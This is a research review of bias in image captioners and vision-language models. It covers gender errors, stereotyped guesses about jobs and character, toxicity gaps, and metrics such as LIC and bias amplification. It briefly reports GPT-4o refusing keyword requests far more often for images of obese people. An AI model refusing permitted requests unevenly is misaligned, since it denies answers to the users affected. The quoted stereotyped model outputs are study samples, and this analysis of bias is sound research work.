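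Equalizer also came closer than the ordinary captioner to the balance of women and men in human captions. In a workshop version of the paper, Burns and colleagues counted 0.47 human captions with female words for every one with male words in the main set. The ratio was 0.27 for the ordinary captioner and 0.44 for Equalizer. On the balanced set in the full paper, the ordinary captioner's ratio was off by 0.51 and Equalizer's by 0.13.

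Results varied by object. In photographs with kitchens, the rate of wrong gender words fell from 27.7% to 18.1%, but in photographs with snowboards it rose from 7.3% to 8.1%. That increase is small and may be noise, but it means the overall improvement can't be assumed to hold in every setting.

To check whether the gender words now depended on the person, the team made heat maps of the image regions that most affected each word. For "man", the hottest point fell on the person 34% of the time with the ordinary captioner and 45% with Equalizer, compared with about 20% for a random point. A second kind of heat map, made by blanking out one part of the image at a time, gave 40% and 51%. The word choice therefore depended more on the person with Equalizer, but in about half the cases the strongest influence was still elsewhere in the image.

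A more direct check was to cover the people in the test photographs. Equalizer should then have used male and female words equally often, but it used male words about twice as often. The versions with only one of the losses used male words roughly three times as often as female words. Equalizer thus reduced the influence of context without removing it. Overall caption quality fell slightly, from 25.2 to 24.3 on METEOR, which like CIDEr measures similarity to human captions.

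### COCO-GB and guided attention

A captioner that relies on context can score well if the test and training photographs have the same pairings of gender and objects. Tang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, calculated that 90% of COCO's 80 object types appear more often with men than with women in the training data. To deal with this, they made two new versions of the test, COCO-GB V1 and V2.

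V1 keeps the usual training data but has a test set of 500 women and 500 men, chosen so that each object is about equally likely to appear with either. V2 uses a new split of the photographs, in which the test pairings of gender and object reverse those in training. For example, the test set shows women on skateboards.

On V1, the captioners the team tested used the wrong gender word for about 12% of people on average, compared with about 8% on the original test set. The average on V1 was 16.7% for women and 7.7% for men. One of the worst, AdapAtt, described 26.8% of women as men but still got respectable scores for caption quality, because one wrong noun barely lowers a score that compares whole sentences. Training directly for a higher CIDEr score increased the error rate for women in three of the four captioners tried. The average increase was about five percentage points.

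Tang and colleagues then built a captioner of their own, GAIC (Guided Attention Image Captioning). It starts from a captioner with attention, a mechanism that gives each region of the image a weight for each word. Training involves these steps:

1. The model writes a caption, and the software records which regions had the most weight for the gender word.
2. The software erases those regions from the photograph.
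3. The model has to describe the damaged photograph, and the target caption is the human one with "man" or "woman" replaced by "person".

If the model relied on a laptop to choose "woman", step 2 erases the laptop, and the model does badly at step 3 because the target caption still mentions the laptop. The model does better if it relied on the person, because the laptop stays visible. Unlike Equalizer, this method needs no outlines of people, though the team also tried a version that used outlines for 10% of the images.

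| Test set | Model | Women: wrong | Women: neutral | Men: wrong | Men: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (balanced) | Starting captioner | 25.1 | 22.7 | 4.4 | 32.9 |
| V1 (balanced) | GAIC | 16.9 | 21.1 | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| V1 (balanced) | GAIC with some outlines | 13.1 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 20.7 |
| V2 (reversed) | Starting captioner | 28.3 | 20.1 | 4.9 | 17.1 |
| V2 (reversed) | GAIC | 18.0 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 20.3 |
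| V2 (reversed) | GAIC with some outlines | 15.2 | 15.7 | 8.1 | 20.5 |

On V1, GAIC made fewer mistakes about women without using "person" instead, and it used fewer neutral words for men. Its caption quality hardly changed, with CIDEr falling from 95.1 to 93.7. On V2, it again made fewer mistakes about women, but its mistakes about men more than doubled. Tang and colleagues count more similar outcomes for women and men as greater fairness, which is reasonable, but part of the similarity comes from the additional mistakes about men.

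It is also unclear whether GAIC works for the intended reason. When the model wrote a gender word, the share of its attention that fell on the person rose only from 23.4% to 25.6%. Another model, trained only to keep attention inside the outlines, reached 29.0% but described women as men more often than GAIC did (21.1%, against 16.9%). Teaching GAIC to write "person" for damaged photographs may have helped for reasons that have little to do with attention.

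### What recent models write

Equalizer and GAIC predate VLMs, and wrong gender words are now much rarer when the person is clearly visible. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) asked six VLMs to describe 1,065 COCO photographs of women and 1,065 of men in one sentence each. Qwen-VL, a model from 2023, used a wrong gender word for 1.0% of the women and 0.1% of the men, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 did so for about 0.5% of each. In all six models, the rates for women and men differed by at most two percentage points.

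The contrast with Equalizer's era is partly due to easier photographs. Xiang and colleagues kept only pictures of one person whose gender in the human captions matched the label from separate annotators. They also counted gender-neutral captions as correct, and some of the models wrote many of them. Phi-3.5-vision named a gender for only 21% of people and MiniCPM-o for 91%, with InternVL3.5, Idefics3 and Qwen3-VL in between.

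Those three and MiniCPM-o all named women's gender more often than men's, as COCO's human writers did in Bhargava's counts. Qwen3-VL, for instance, named the gender of 83% of women and 72% of men. Such captions use "a woman" and "a person" more often than the photographs justify, and readers may come to assume that the "person" is a man.

How often a model names gender is easy to change. When Xiang and colleagues put eight example captions with gender words in the prompt, Phi-3.5-vision's rate of naming gender rose from 21% to about 91%. Evidently, the model could already tell women from men in most of these photographs and had been writing "person" as a matter of style.

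Context still affects the probabilities of male and female words. *Hide and Seek* (2026) estimated how far individual objects shift ten captioning models towards one or the other. A tie shifted nine of the models towards male words, and a cake shifted seven towards female words. A model can be influenced in this way and still get very few words wrong, because strong evidence about the person can outweigh the effect of an object, as in the example of the clearly visible snowboarder.

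To test how models describe people whose gender isn't visible, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, about 60 per occupation, and had a person check that none showed signs of gender. They then asked four VLMs to describe what "this person" was doing. Two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost always gave a neutral answer. LLaVA-1.6 often guessed a gender, mostly male. It called 80% of the delivery drivers men, but also 57% of the cleaners, although most cleaners in the American workforce are women. A model guessing from the occupation would have called the cleaners women, so this looks more like a general male default.

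The near-perfect neutrality of the other three models may not hold in ordinary use, because the pictures were artificial and the request included the word "person". When Marin-Llobet and colleagues made the models choose between male and female, all four mostly guessed male.

Results on real photographs are less reassuring, but they cover only LLaVA. *BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used COCO photographs that annotators had marked "unsure" for gender, for example because the person faced away from the camera. LLaVA-1.5 used a gender word in 36% of its captions for these photographs, and LLaVA-NeXT, the same version of LLaVA-1.6 that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested, did so in 16%.

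### When one fix undoes another

Lin and colleagues also tried some remedies. The simplest was to instruct the model not to assign a gender when the picture leaves it ambiguous, and they tested two wordings of this instruction. They also tried LIBRA, an earlier system that edits finished captions. The table shows the percentage of captions with a gender word. Ideally, a remedy would lower the "unsure" figures and leave the "clear" figures unchanged.

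| Remedy | LLaVA-1.5: unsure | LLaVA-1.5: clear | LLaVA-NeXT: unsure | LLaVA-NeXT: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| Instruction, first wording | 21.8 | 61.8 | 8.3 | 48.9 |
| Instruction, second wording | 16.3 | 54.9 | 7.1 | 38.7 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 69.0 | 93.4 |

The instructions removed about half of the unwarranted words, but they also removed many words that the picture supported. With the second wording, LLaVA-NeXT named a gender for 39% of the people whose gender was clear to the annotators, down from 73%. Someone who wants captions to avoid gender might welcome that, but a blind reader who wants to know what a sighted person would see loses information.

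LIBRA, by contrast, restored gender words in clear cases and quadrupled the unwarranted ones in LLaVA-NeXT's captions. Lin and colleagues counted gender words without checking whether they were right, so LIBRA may also have corrected some wrong ones. But an editor that improves captions by putting in the right gender word will do harm when the picture doesn't show which word is right.

A single error rate would hide these differences, so developers need to test a remedy separately on clear and unclear photographs, and to count neutral captions as well as wrong ones.

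### Transgender and non-binary people

For transgender and non-binary people, the important mistake is misgendering, which means using a word that doesn't match the person's gender. The error rates above don't measure this. As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, nobody asked the people in COCO's photographs about their gender, so the labels record only how they looked to others. If a caption calls a transgender man "a woman" and the annotators made the same mistake, the caption is counted as correct.

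Better recognition of visible gender does not solve this problem, because a captioner that agrees with onlookers more often will also repeat more of their mistakes. A neutral word avoids the mistake, but these tests can't show whether a model writes "person" in response to the risk of misgendering someone or because it uses that word for most people anyway.

Research on misgendering by machines also covers systems that output a gender label instead of a description, the subject of *Fairness through Feedback* (2025). Giving a model another label to choose from does little by itself. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gave InternVL2-8B the options "female", "male", "nonbinary" and "unclear" for people in generated pictures. The model labelled 332 of 5,675,715 people "nonbinary". These people were invented and had no gender identity, so the count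 is not an error rate. But non-binary people don't look any particular way, and a model can't tell how someone identifies from a picture alone.

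## Occupation, character and looks in longer descriptions

A one-sentence caption may need only a noun for the person in a photograph. A paragraph has room for the person's job, mood, character and circumstances, most of which a photograph can't show. For the person in the kitchen, "wearing an apron" is visible. "A cook" is an inference that the apron and stove make more likely, but they fit someone making dinner at home just as well. "Hard-working" is unsupported, because a single photograph can't show how hard somebody usually works.

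A model can describe something visible inaccurately. It can also make different inferences about different groups, for example by calling a man in an apron a chef and a woman in an apron a housewife. An unsupported claim is a fault even if the model makes it equally often about everyone, because readers will assume the picture shows it.

Long captions can mix all of these. One of COCO's human writers described a girl sitting at a table with sandwiches and milk. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a much longer caption of the same photograph from ShareGPT4V, a dataset of detailed captions by a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The longer caption mentions the girl's green shirt, but also describes her as "savoring the flavors" and cites a man on a sofa behind her as a sign of a family meal.

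### Guesses about jobs

Researchers use counterfactual images, sets made to differ only in one attribute of the person shown, to test whether a guess depends on the person or the surroundings. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used an image generator to make four versions of each of 50 scenes, showing a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. They checked by hand that the four versions matched closely.

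In 20 of the scenes, the person's job was ambiguous. Four early VLMs had to choose between two jobs for each person, one held mostly by men in the United States and one held mostly by women. All four chose the male-dominated job significantly more often for men than for women. They tended to label men in scrubs as doctors and women in scrubs as nurses, and men wearing headsets as system administrators and women wearing them as receptionists.

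The fault in these answers is unequal treatment rather than inaccuracy, since the people don't exist and have no jobs. Fraser and Kiritchenko would accept a model's responses as unbiased if it either said the question can't be answered from the picture or gave the same answers for all four versions. The models declined to choose at most 14% of the time.

A second test used 20 everyday scenes, such as cooking or riding a bus, and five questions about social status. The results were more mixed. Two models gave white people significantly higher status than Black people, a third leaned the same way, and the fourth did not. The pattern was most consistent for the question about where the person lived. All four models were more likely to place white people in the suburbs and Black people in the inner city.

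The gender pattern also appeared in newer models given real faces. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) asked seven open VLMs to choose between pairs of jobs for portraits of 462 people, all with neutral expressions and identical clothing. For 19 pairs of gender-stereotyped jobs, the models' choices differed significantly between women and men in 93.2% of the tests, always in the stereotyped direction. For 12 pairs of jobs stereotyped by race, choices differed significantly in 35.7% of the tests, and nearly all of those differences matched the stereotype.

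Some models exaggerate the real imbalance in an occupation. In *ModSCAN* (2024), VLMs chose between faces for a given job, and for some jobs, such as nurse, their choices were more skewed than the actual workforce. Even a model that had learned the real proportions exactly could exaggerate the imbalance by always picking the more likely option, as with the cook in the kitchen.

*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (Desai, Roy and Chakraborty, 2026) tested five open VLMs on 420 cropped photographs of faces, 30 for each combination of two genders and seven racial groups. The models had to choose from a list of 32 occupations, and in some runs they also wrote a reason in their own words. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose "engineer" for one smiling man and wrote that the smile suggested a friendly, confident professional. For a smiling woman, it chose "homemaker" and wrote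 that people associate smiling with homemakers.

The smile can't explain the difference, since both people were smiling. Desai and colleagues suggest that the models often justify a choice with a reason it didn't depend on. A reason may therefore lead readers to trust the guess more without giving them better grounds to. Asking for reasons also left the overall skew in place. The models still chose "homemaker" and "social worker" mostly for women, especially Indian women, and "criminal" and "business owner" mostly for men.

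The smile example illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. The prompt also required the models to choose an occupation "despite the limited context", so the experiment measures how they guess when they have to, but can't show how often they would guess in an ordinary description.

### Stories, backgrounds and character

Free text can reveal biases that a forced choice misses. Fraser and Kiritchenko used ten scenes that could be innocent or criminal, such as a person opening a window who might be the homeowner or a burglar. When the models had to choose between the two, their answers did not differ significantly for Black and white people. They then gave the same models six open-ended requests, including a detailed description, a story and a list of five keywords, and compared the words in the answers. This time they found clear bias against Black men or Black women in three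 of the ten scenes.

One of those scenes showed a person in an orange prison jumpsuit. All four models used words related to crime or prison for the Black man, three did so for the white man, and none did for the white woman. mPLUG-Owl, writing in the white woman's voice, described feeling "comfortable and confident in my orange suit". Inferring "prisoner" from the clothes is reasonable here, but the models showed bias by doing so for some people and not for others.

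In two scenes, mPLUG-Owl also described a nonexistent gun when the person was Black. But in a scene with a ski mask, MiniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal. Each group had just one picture per scene, so a quirk of a single picture could have caused some of these differences.

The invented backgrounds differed too. LLaVA made a Black man out running into "Zavier", who grew up in a poor neighbourhood with few opportunities, and a white woman running into "Sophia", whose parents were successful in business and who went to a top private school. The problem is that hardship went mainly to Black characters, not that the model made up childhoods, since the requests invited invention.

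Fraser and Kiritchenko are unsure whether an ideal story should ignore race, since a story about a Black character might reasonably acknowledge discrimination. Their doubt is fair for fiction but matters less for a description of a photograph, because a photograph doesn't show a person's childhood and a captioner has no reason to mention it.

Fifty scenes are too few to catch rare outputs. In *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024) used about 171,000 generated images of people in various occupations. Each set of images kept the scene nearly constant and varied race and gender, or one of these and a physical characteristic such as body size, age or tattoos. Five open VLMs and GPT-4o produced over 57 million answers. Most were free text, though some prompts asked for a numerical rating.

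One of the team's measures uses Perspective, a tool that scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be toxic. If $t(g)$ is the score of the answer for the image showing group $g$, the measure for one set of images is

$$\text{MaxToxicity} = \max_g t(g) - \min_g t(g)$$

If a model's answers score 0.45 for one person in a set and 0.05 for everyone else, MaxToxicity is 0.40. The table gives the 90th percentile (the value that one score in ten exceeded) for two requests, one for a description of the image and one for five keywords on the person's characteristics.

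| Model | Race and gender varied: description | Race and gender varied: keywords | Physical traits and gender varied: description | Physical traits and gender varied: keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
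| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Gaps were small when the models described the image and much larger when they had to characterise the person, even though five keywords are far shorter than a detailed description. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the bias, and it matters less than whether the answer has to go beyond what is visible. Part of the contrast may come from the scoring, however, since one insulting word probably raises the score of a five-word list more than that of a long paragraph.

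MaxToxicity would also be slightly above zero without any bias, because sampling makes answers vary even for identical images, so the highest and lowest scores in a set differ a little. The small gaps for descriptions could be partly noise, but the large gaps follow a pattern that noise would not produce. Where race and gender varied, Black people accounted for 40% to 50% of the most toxic answers in the sets with the largest gaps. The open models also produced their most toxic text about Black people when the team used 4,934 real photographs, so the image generator alone probably didn't cause the result.

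Howard and colleagues then listed the words that each model used more for one group than for others and had GPT-4o pick out those that could reinforce a stereotype. In a manual check, 82% of its picks were right. The lists include "basketball" and "inner-city" for Black men, and "studious" and "reserved" for young Asian people. The lists show which group each word was used more for, but a listed word may still be rare, and the team report that most descriptions were neutral about race and gender.

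Another approach is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder not to judge people by race, gender, age or body type. The best of five instructions cut the 90th percentile for keywords by 0.16 to 0.21 in three models when physical traits and gender varied. It barely helped BakLLaVA and made LLaVA-Gemma slightly worse, so a developer would have to test such an instruction on each model before relying on it.

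### Attractiveness

People tend to assume that good-looking strangers have unrelated virtues, such as intelligence or honesty. Psychologists call this the attractiveness halo effect. Gulati and colleagues tested for it by comparing each of 462 portraits with a copy altered by a beauty filter. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive after the filter and none less attractive.

The seven VLMs chose between two answers, such as "confident" and "insecure", for each face. They had no neutral option. The team reversed the order of the answers and repeated the questions to reduce the effects of wording and chance. Across 91 pairs of jobs, traits and circumstances, the filter significantly changed a model's choices for 83.8% of the pairs on average. For the 33 pairs that set a good trait against a bad one, the figure was 92.6%, and in nearly all of these cases the filtered faces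 got the good trait more often. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher averages, but its detailed results support these.)

These percentages show how often the team detected an effect, not how large it was. With hundreds of faces and repeated questions, even a small shift can be statistically significant. The filter may also have changed more than attractiveness, for example by making a face look younger or more feminine.

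Even so, the direction is so consistent that the models clearly respond to the altered look of a face when they judge character. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, by Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, tested whether 43 CLIP models, a type of model which many VLMs use to process images, share people's first impressions of faces, and found signs of the same tendency. Neither study had a model write a description, so it remains unclear how often a VLM would call a stranger "confident" without being asked, or whether it would do so more for attractive people. But none of the faces supports the word "confident", so a captioner that used it equally often for everybody would still be making unsupported claims.

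### Body size, age, dress and disability

Body size produced some of the largest differences in the study by Howard and colleagues. When the images varied by physical traits and gender, those of obese people accounted for 60% to 80% of the most toxic answers in the sets with the largest gaps. The lists of words for obese Latino people include "overweight", "diabetes" and "lazy". "Overweight" describes something visible, though a reader may find it hurtful or irrelevant. "Diabetes" is a medical guess, and "lazy" is a judgement of character that no photograph supports. Some of the toxicity scores may reflect blunt words for a visible trait, such as "fat", but bluntness can't explain "lazy" or "incompetent".

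Similarly, all the models' keywords included the fewest words related to competence for obese people and old people. The models' numerical ratings of people's job performance or suitability as a candidate mostly did not differ between groups, but obese people tended to get lower scores. Nobody could rate job performance from a photograph, so the models are wrong to make the judgement at all, as well as to make it unequally.

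GPT-4o refused the request for keywords 4% to 6% of the time when the image showed an obese person, about five times as often as for other groups. These refusals probably kept some offensive text from users and partly explain the model's low toxicity scores. Developers can train a model to refuse, but refusals that depend on who is in the picture are also unequal treatment, because an obese person who asks about their own photograph is more likely to get no answer.

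There is less evidence on age. The word lists for old men include "grumpy", "forgetful" and "wise". These stereotypes are partly flattering, but a photograph doesn't support any of them. Gulati and colleagues found significant differences between age groups for 69% of their pairs on average, but they again used forced choices and did not measure how large the differences were.

The evidence on dress is mostly examples. Desai and colleagues reproduce an answer in which Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose "criminal" for a man and cited his turban, and another in which LLaVA-1.5-13B chose "homemaker" for a man in a turban. Gemma-3-4B linked a hijab to social work, teaching and homemaking, and LLaVA-1.5-7B treated a pink shirt and hat as signs of a homemaker. In each case the model identified the clothing correctly but inferred something that doesn't follow from it. A captioner can't avoid the problem by ignoring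 clothing, because some clothing, such as a police uniform, is good evidence of a job.

None of these experiments varied disability. Howard and colleagues mention an earlier set of images that covers disability, religion and sexual orientation, but researchers have mainly used it to test models like CLIP, not captioners. This research therefore leaves largely open how VLMs describe disabled people. A useful test would separate visible details, such as "uses a wheelchair", from inferences, such as "brave" or "dependent".

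### Typical faces and sexualised descriptions

Psychologists have found that people stereotype members of a racial or gender group more when those members look more typical of the group. The evidence that VLMs do the same is weak, and comes mainly from experiments that measured how similar a model's short stories about different people were. *Vision-Language Models Generate More Homogeneous Stories for Phenotypically Black Individuals* (Lee and Jeon, 2024) used computer-generated faces and found that three VLMs wrote slightly more similar stories about faces that looked more typically Black. The differences were between 0.04 and 0.15 standard deviations.

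*Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on photographs of 40 real people and did not find this effect in any of them. In Llama-3.2, which both studies tested, the effect was reversed. All four models wrote more uniform stories about faces more typical of their gender, but uniform stories are not necessarily demeaning. The only racial association that appeared consistently in the content was between Black people and basketball. An earlier paper, *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024), made a stronger claim about GPT-4V, but Lee withdrew the paper later that year.

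Sexualised descriptions of women deserve more direct study than they have had, given their potential for harm. According to the survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024), Wolfe and colleagues found in 2023 that nine CLIP models trained on web data showed a bias towards sexual objectification, which means treating a person as a body and not as someone with thoughts and feelings. This bias might or might not appear in the captions written by a model built on CLIP.

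The word lists by Howard and colleagues are closer to captions, since they come from free text. For Black women, they include "busty" and "curvy" from several models and "sexy" from two. But the lists don't give the share of descriptions that contained such words, and some prompts asked the model to write as the person or invent a background. The lists therefore show that VLMs can sexualise women in open-ended text, but not how often they do so in ordinary captions.

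### What extra detail adds

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues tested whether asking only for more detail, and not for character, also invites bias. They compared COCO's human captions with three sets of "enriched" captions for the same photographs. One was ShareGPT4V. For the other two, FuseCap and CapsFusion, a text-only model expanded existing captions using the output of other vision programs. The team then trained copies of BLIP, an existing captioner, on each set and examined the captions these copies wrote.

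In the table, coverage is the percentage of the objects in a photograph that the caption mentions. LIC measures how much more accurately a classifier can guess a person's gender from the model's captions than from human ones. The mention gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between how often captions mention an object in photographs of men and in photographs of women. The last column gives the percentage of mentioned objects that are not in the photograph. The human captions have an LIC of zero by definition because they are the reference.

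| Captions | Length in tokens | Coverage | Wrong gender (%) | LIC | Mention gap | Invented objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 11 | 42.6 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 44.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 59.4 | 3.2 | 14.3 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 61.7 | 2.5 | 17.4 | 24.9 | 5.7 |
| BLIP trained on human captions | 11 | 45.7 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 7.8 | 3.1 |
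| BLIP trained on CapsFusion | 15 | 48.0 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| BLIP trained on FuseCap | 42 | 56.9 | 4.8 | 17.3 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| BLIP trained on ShareGPT4V | 154 | 56.3 | 3.4 | 14.3 | 30.5 | 6.9 |

The captions that covered more objects had higher LIC scores and also mentioned more objects that weren't in the image. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions bring more gender bias, but their comparison is based on four sets of captions made in very different ways. LIC can also be high without bias, because a caption that correctly mentions a beard or a dress makes gender easier to guess, and longer captions have more room for such details.

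The mention gap is stronger evidence of unequal treatment. Whether a caption mentioned an object depended far more on the person's gender in ShareGPT4V's captions than in human ones. For example, human writers mentioned handbags about equally often for women and men, while ShareGPT4V mentioned them much more often for men. The model may treat a handbag as more worth mentioning when a man carries it, much as human writers mention race more often when a person isn't white.

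BLIP picked up many of these faults from its training captions. The team report that training on enriched captions increased gender bias by 30.9% on average, though the results were not uniform. The copy trained on ShareGPT4V had a larger mention gap than its training data but a lower LIC. It also used the wrong gender word about as often as the copy trained on human captions (3.4% compared with 3.1%). In this case, enriched captions made the model only slightly less accurate about gender but made its choice of details much more unequal.

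A later comparison gave a different result for gender. *LOTUS* (Hirota, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked five open VLMs on the quality, invented content and bias of their detailed descriptions of COCO photographs. It measured bias as the difference in quality scores between photographs of women and men, or of people with darker and lighter skin. The more descriptive models had smaller gender gaps and larger skin-tone gaps. These correlations were 0.74 and −0.65, but with only five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The two papers also measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other.

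The team's counts of the words themselves are more informative. The table shows the percentage of captions that used a matching gender word and the percentage that used a racial word.

| Model | Descriptiveness (0 to 1) | Gender word: women | Gender word: men | Racial word: darker skin | Racial word: lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.11 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.22 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
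| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.34 | 77.9 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.40 | 75.3 | 78.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 1.00 | 41.0 | 40.7 | 7.0 | 2.9 |

Qwen2-VL was by far the most descriptive model that Hirota, Li and colleagues tested, but it mentioned gender the least. This doesn't support their suggestion that descriptive models have smaller gender gaps because they mention everyone's gender. Qwen2-VL also used racial words more than twice as often for people with darker skin, which fits the tendency of human captions to treat white as the default. But descriptiveness had almost no relation to the racial gap among the other four models, so this pattern may be specific to Qwen2-VL rather than a general effect of more descriptive captions.

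Qwen2-VL also had the lowest rate of invented objects of the five models, but only 54% of the individual statements in its captions passed an automatic check against the photograph, compared with 66% for LLaVA-1.5. This may be because its errors were more about what people were doing or feeling than about which objects were present. The checking program may also have failed to recognise some correct details.

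The five models in *LOTUS* are small and old, and stronger models write better captions. In *CapArena*, which collected human votes on more than 6,000 pairs of detailed captions, leading models such as GPT-4o matched or outperformed human writers, while most open models did worse. Voters compare captions of the same photograph, so they can notice missing or invented objects but can't tell whether the model would have called a different person in the same apron a chef.

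## Scores for bias in captions, and the labels they depend on

Researchers who compare thousands of captions have to reduce them to a few numbers. The common scores measure different things, so a captioner can improve on one and get worse on another. Nearly all of these scores also require someone to label the people in the pictures.

### Directional bias amplification

If most training photographs of people painting show women, a model may learn to report painting whenever it sees a woman, or to report a woman whenever it sees an easel. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, introduced a score that separates these errors. For a group $a$ (such as women) and a kind of content $t$ (such as painting), it compares the model's predictions with the data:

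$$\Delta_{at} = \begin{cases} P(\text{model reports } t \mid a) - P(t \mid a) & \text{group to content} \\ P(\text{model reports } a \mid t) - P(a \mid t) & \text{content to group} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{BiasAmp} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{a,t} s_{at}\, \Delta_{at}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of groups and $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of kinds of content. The sign $s_{at}$ is +1 if $a$ and $t$ occur together in the data more often than they would by chance, and −1 otherwise. A positive score means the model strengthens the associations in its data.

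Suppose 30 of 40 women in the data are painting, and 10 of 40 men. A model describes 36 of the women as painting, and the correct number of men. The difference is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 for women and 0 for men, so the group-to-content score is their average, 0.075. The score in the other direction uses the 40 pictures of painting, 30 of which show women. If the model labels the person a woman in 34 of them, it over-reports women by 0.10 and under-reports men by 0.10, and the score is 0.10.

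By an older score, an image classifier trained on COCO strengthened the link between men and keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky found that it reported keyboards in 0.20% of the pictures of men, although 0.32% contained one. But it labelled the person a man in 78% of the pictures with keyboards, when the true figure was 70%. The problem was how the classifier guessed gender, so better keyboard recognition would not have fixed it.

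A captioner that reproduced every stereotype in COCO at the original rate would score zero, because a zero means only that the model matches its data. The scores can also depend heavily on the classifier's cut-off. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted it so that the classifier predicted men at the correct overall rate, the older amplification score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Scores like these also vary between training runs of the same model, yet 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed gave no error bars.

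### LIC

Counting words works badly for sentences. It treats "cooking" and "making dinner" as unrelated, and it counts "a man is not cooking" as cooking. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, proposed a score that uses the whole caption, called LIC (Leakage for Image Captioning). To calculate it for gender:

1. Replace words such as "woman" and "his" with a neutral marker in both the human captions and the model's.
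2. Replace any word in the human captions that the model never uses, because a richer vocabulary would give away more clues.
3. Train one classifier to guess the person's gender from the human captions, and another to guess it from the model's.
4. Give each caption the classifier's confidence if the guess is right, and zero if it is wrong.
5. Subtract the average for the human captions from the average for the model's.

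Suppose four human captions score 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0, an average of 0.375, and the model's captions for the same pictures score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, an average of 0.60. LIC is the difference, 0.225, or 22.5 on the 100-point scale most papers use. If captions reveal nothing about gender, the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so the average score would be 0.25.

The team tested nine captioners trained on COCO: seven ordinary models (NIC, SAT, FC, Att2in, UpDn, Transformer and OSCAR), Equalizer, and NIC+, the captioner Equalizer started from. All nine had a positive LIC for gender. NIC had the lowest, at 3.7, and Equalizer, which was built to reduce gender bias, had the worst, at 11.8.

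| Score | NIC+ | Equalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender words (%) | 12.9 | 7.7 |
| Captions with male words per caption with female words | 2.89 | 1.91 |
| LIC | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| Directional amplification, object to gender (×100) | 2.08 | 3.05 |
| Directional amplification, gender to object (×100) | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| CIDEr (caption quality) | 84.4 | 83.0 |

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia explain that Equalizer tends to add words strongly associated with the gender it has named, such as "suit" and "tie" for men, even when those things aren't in the picture. Wang and Russakovsky found similar captions for women. Equalizer correctly changed "man" to "woman" in a caption for a picture of someone at a market, but it also added a red dress and an umbrella. LIC hides the word "woman", so the correction doesn't improve the model's score, but the invented dress makes it worse.

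Part of the increase may come from Equalizer making fewer gender errors, which can lead to a worse (higher) LIC even if its captions are no more stereotyped. Suppose NIC+ calls a woman a man and gives her a tie. The classifier wrongly guesses "male", so the caption scores zero. If Equalizer calls her a woman and gives her a handbag, the classifier guesses correctly and the caption might score 0.8. Both captions are stereotyped, but only the second raises LIC. The paper doesn't separate this effect from that of the invented dresses and ties.

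LIC also depends on the classifier used to analyse the captions. The results above used an LSTM trained from scratch. With a fine-tuned version of BERT, a pretrained language model, NIC's score fell from 3.7 to −0.8. NIC still had the lowest score and Equalizer the highest, so LIC seems fairly reliable for comparing models whose scores are far apart. But the claim that every captioner amplifies gender bias depends on the choice of classifier. The evidence on race is weaker still, because the test set had only 220 pictures and LIC for skin colour ranged from 4.5 to 8.6 with the LSTM but from 0.3 to 4.3 with the fine-tuned BERT.

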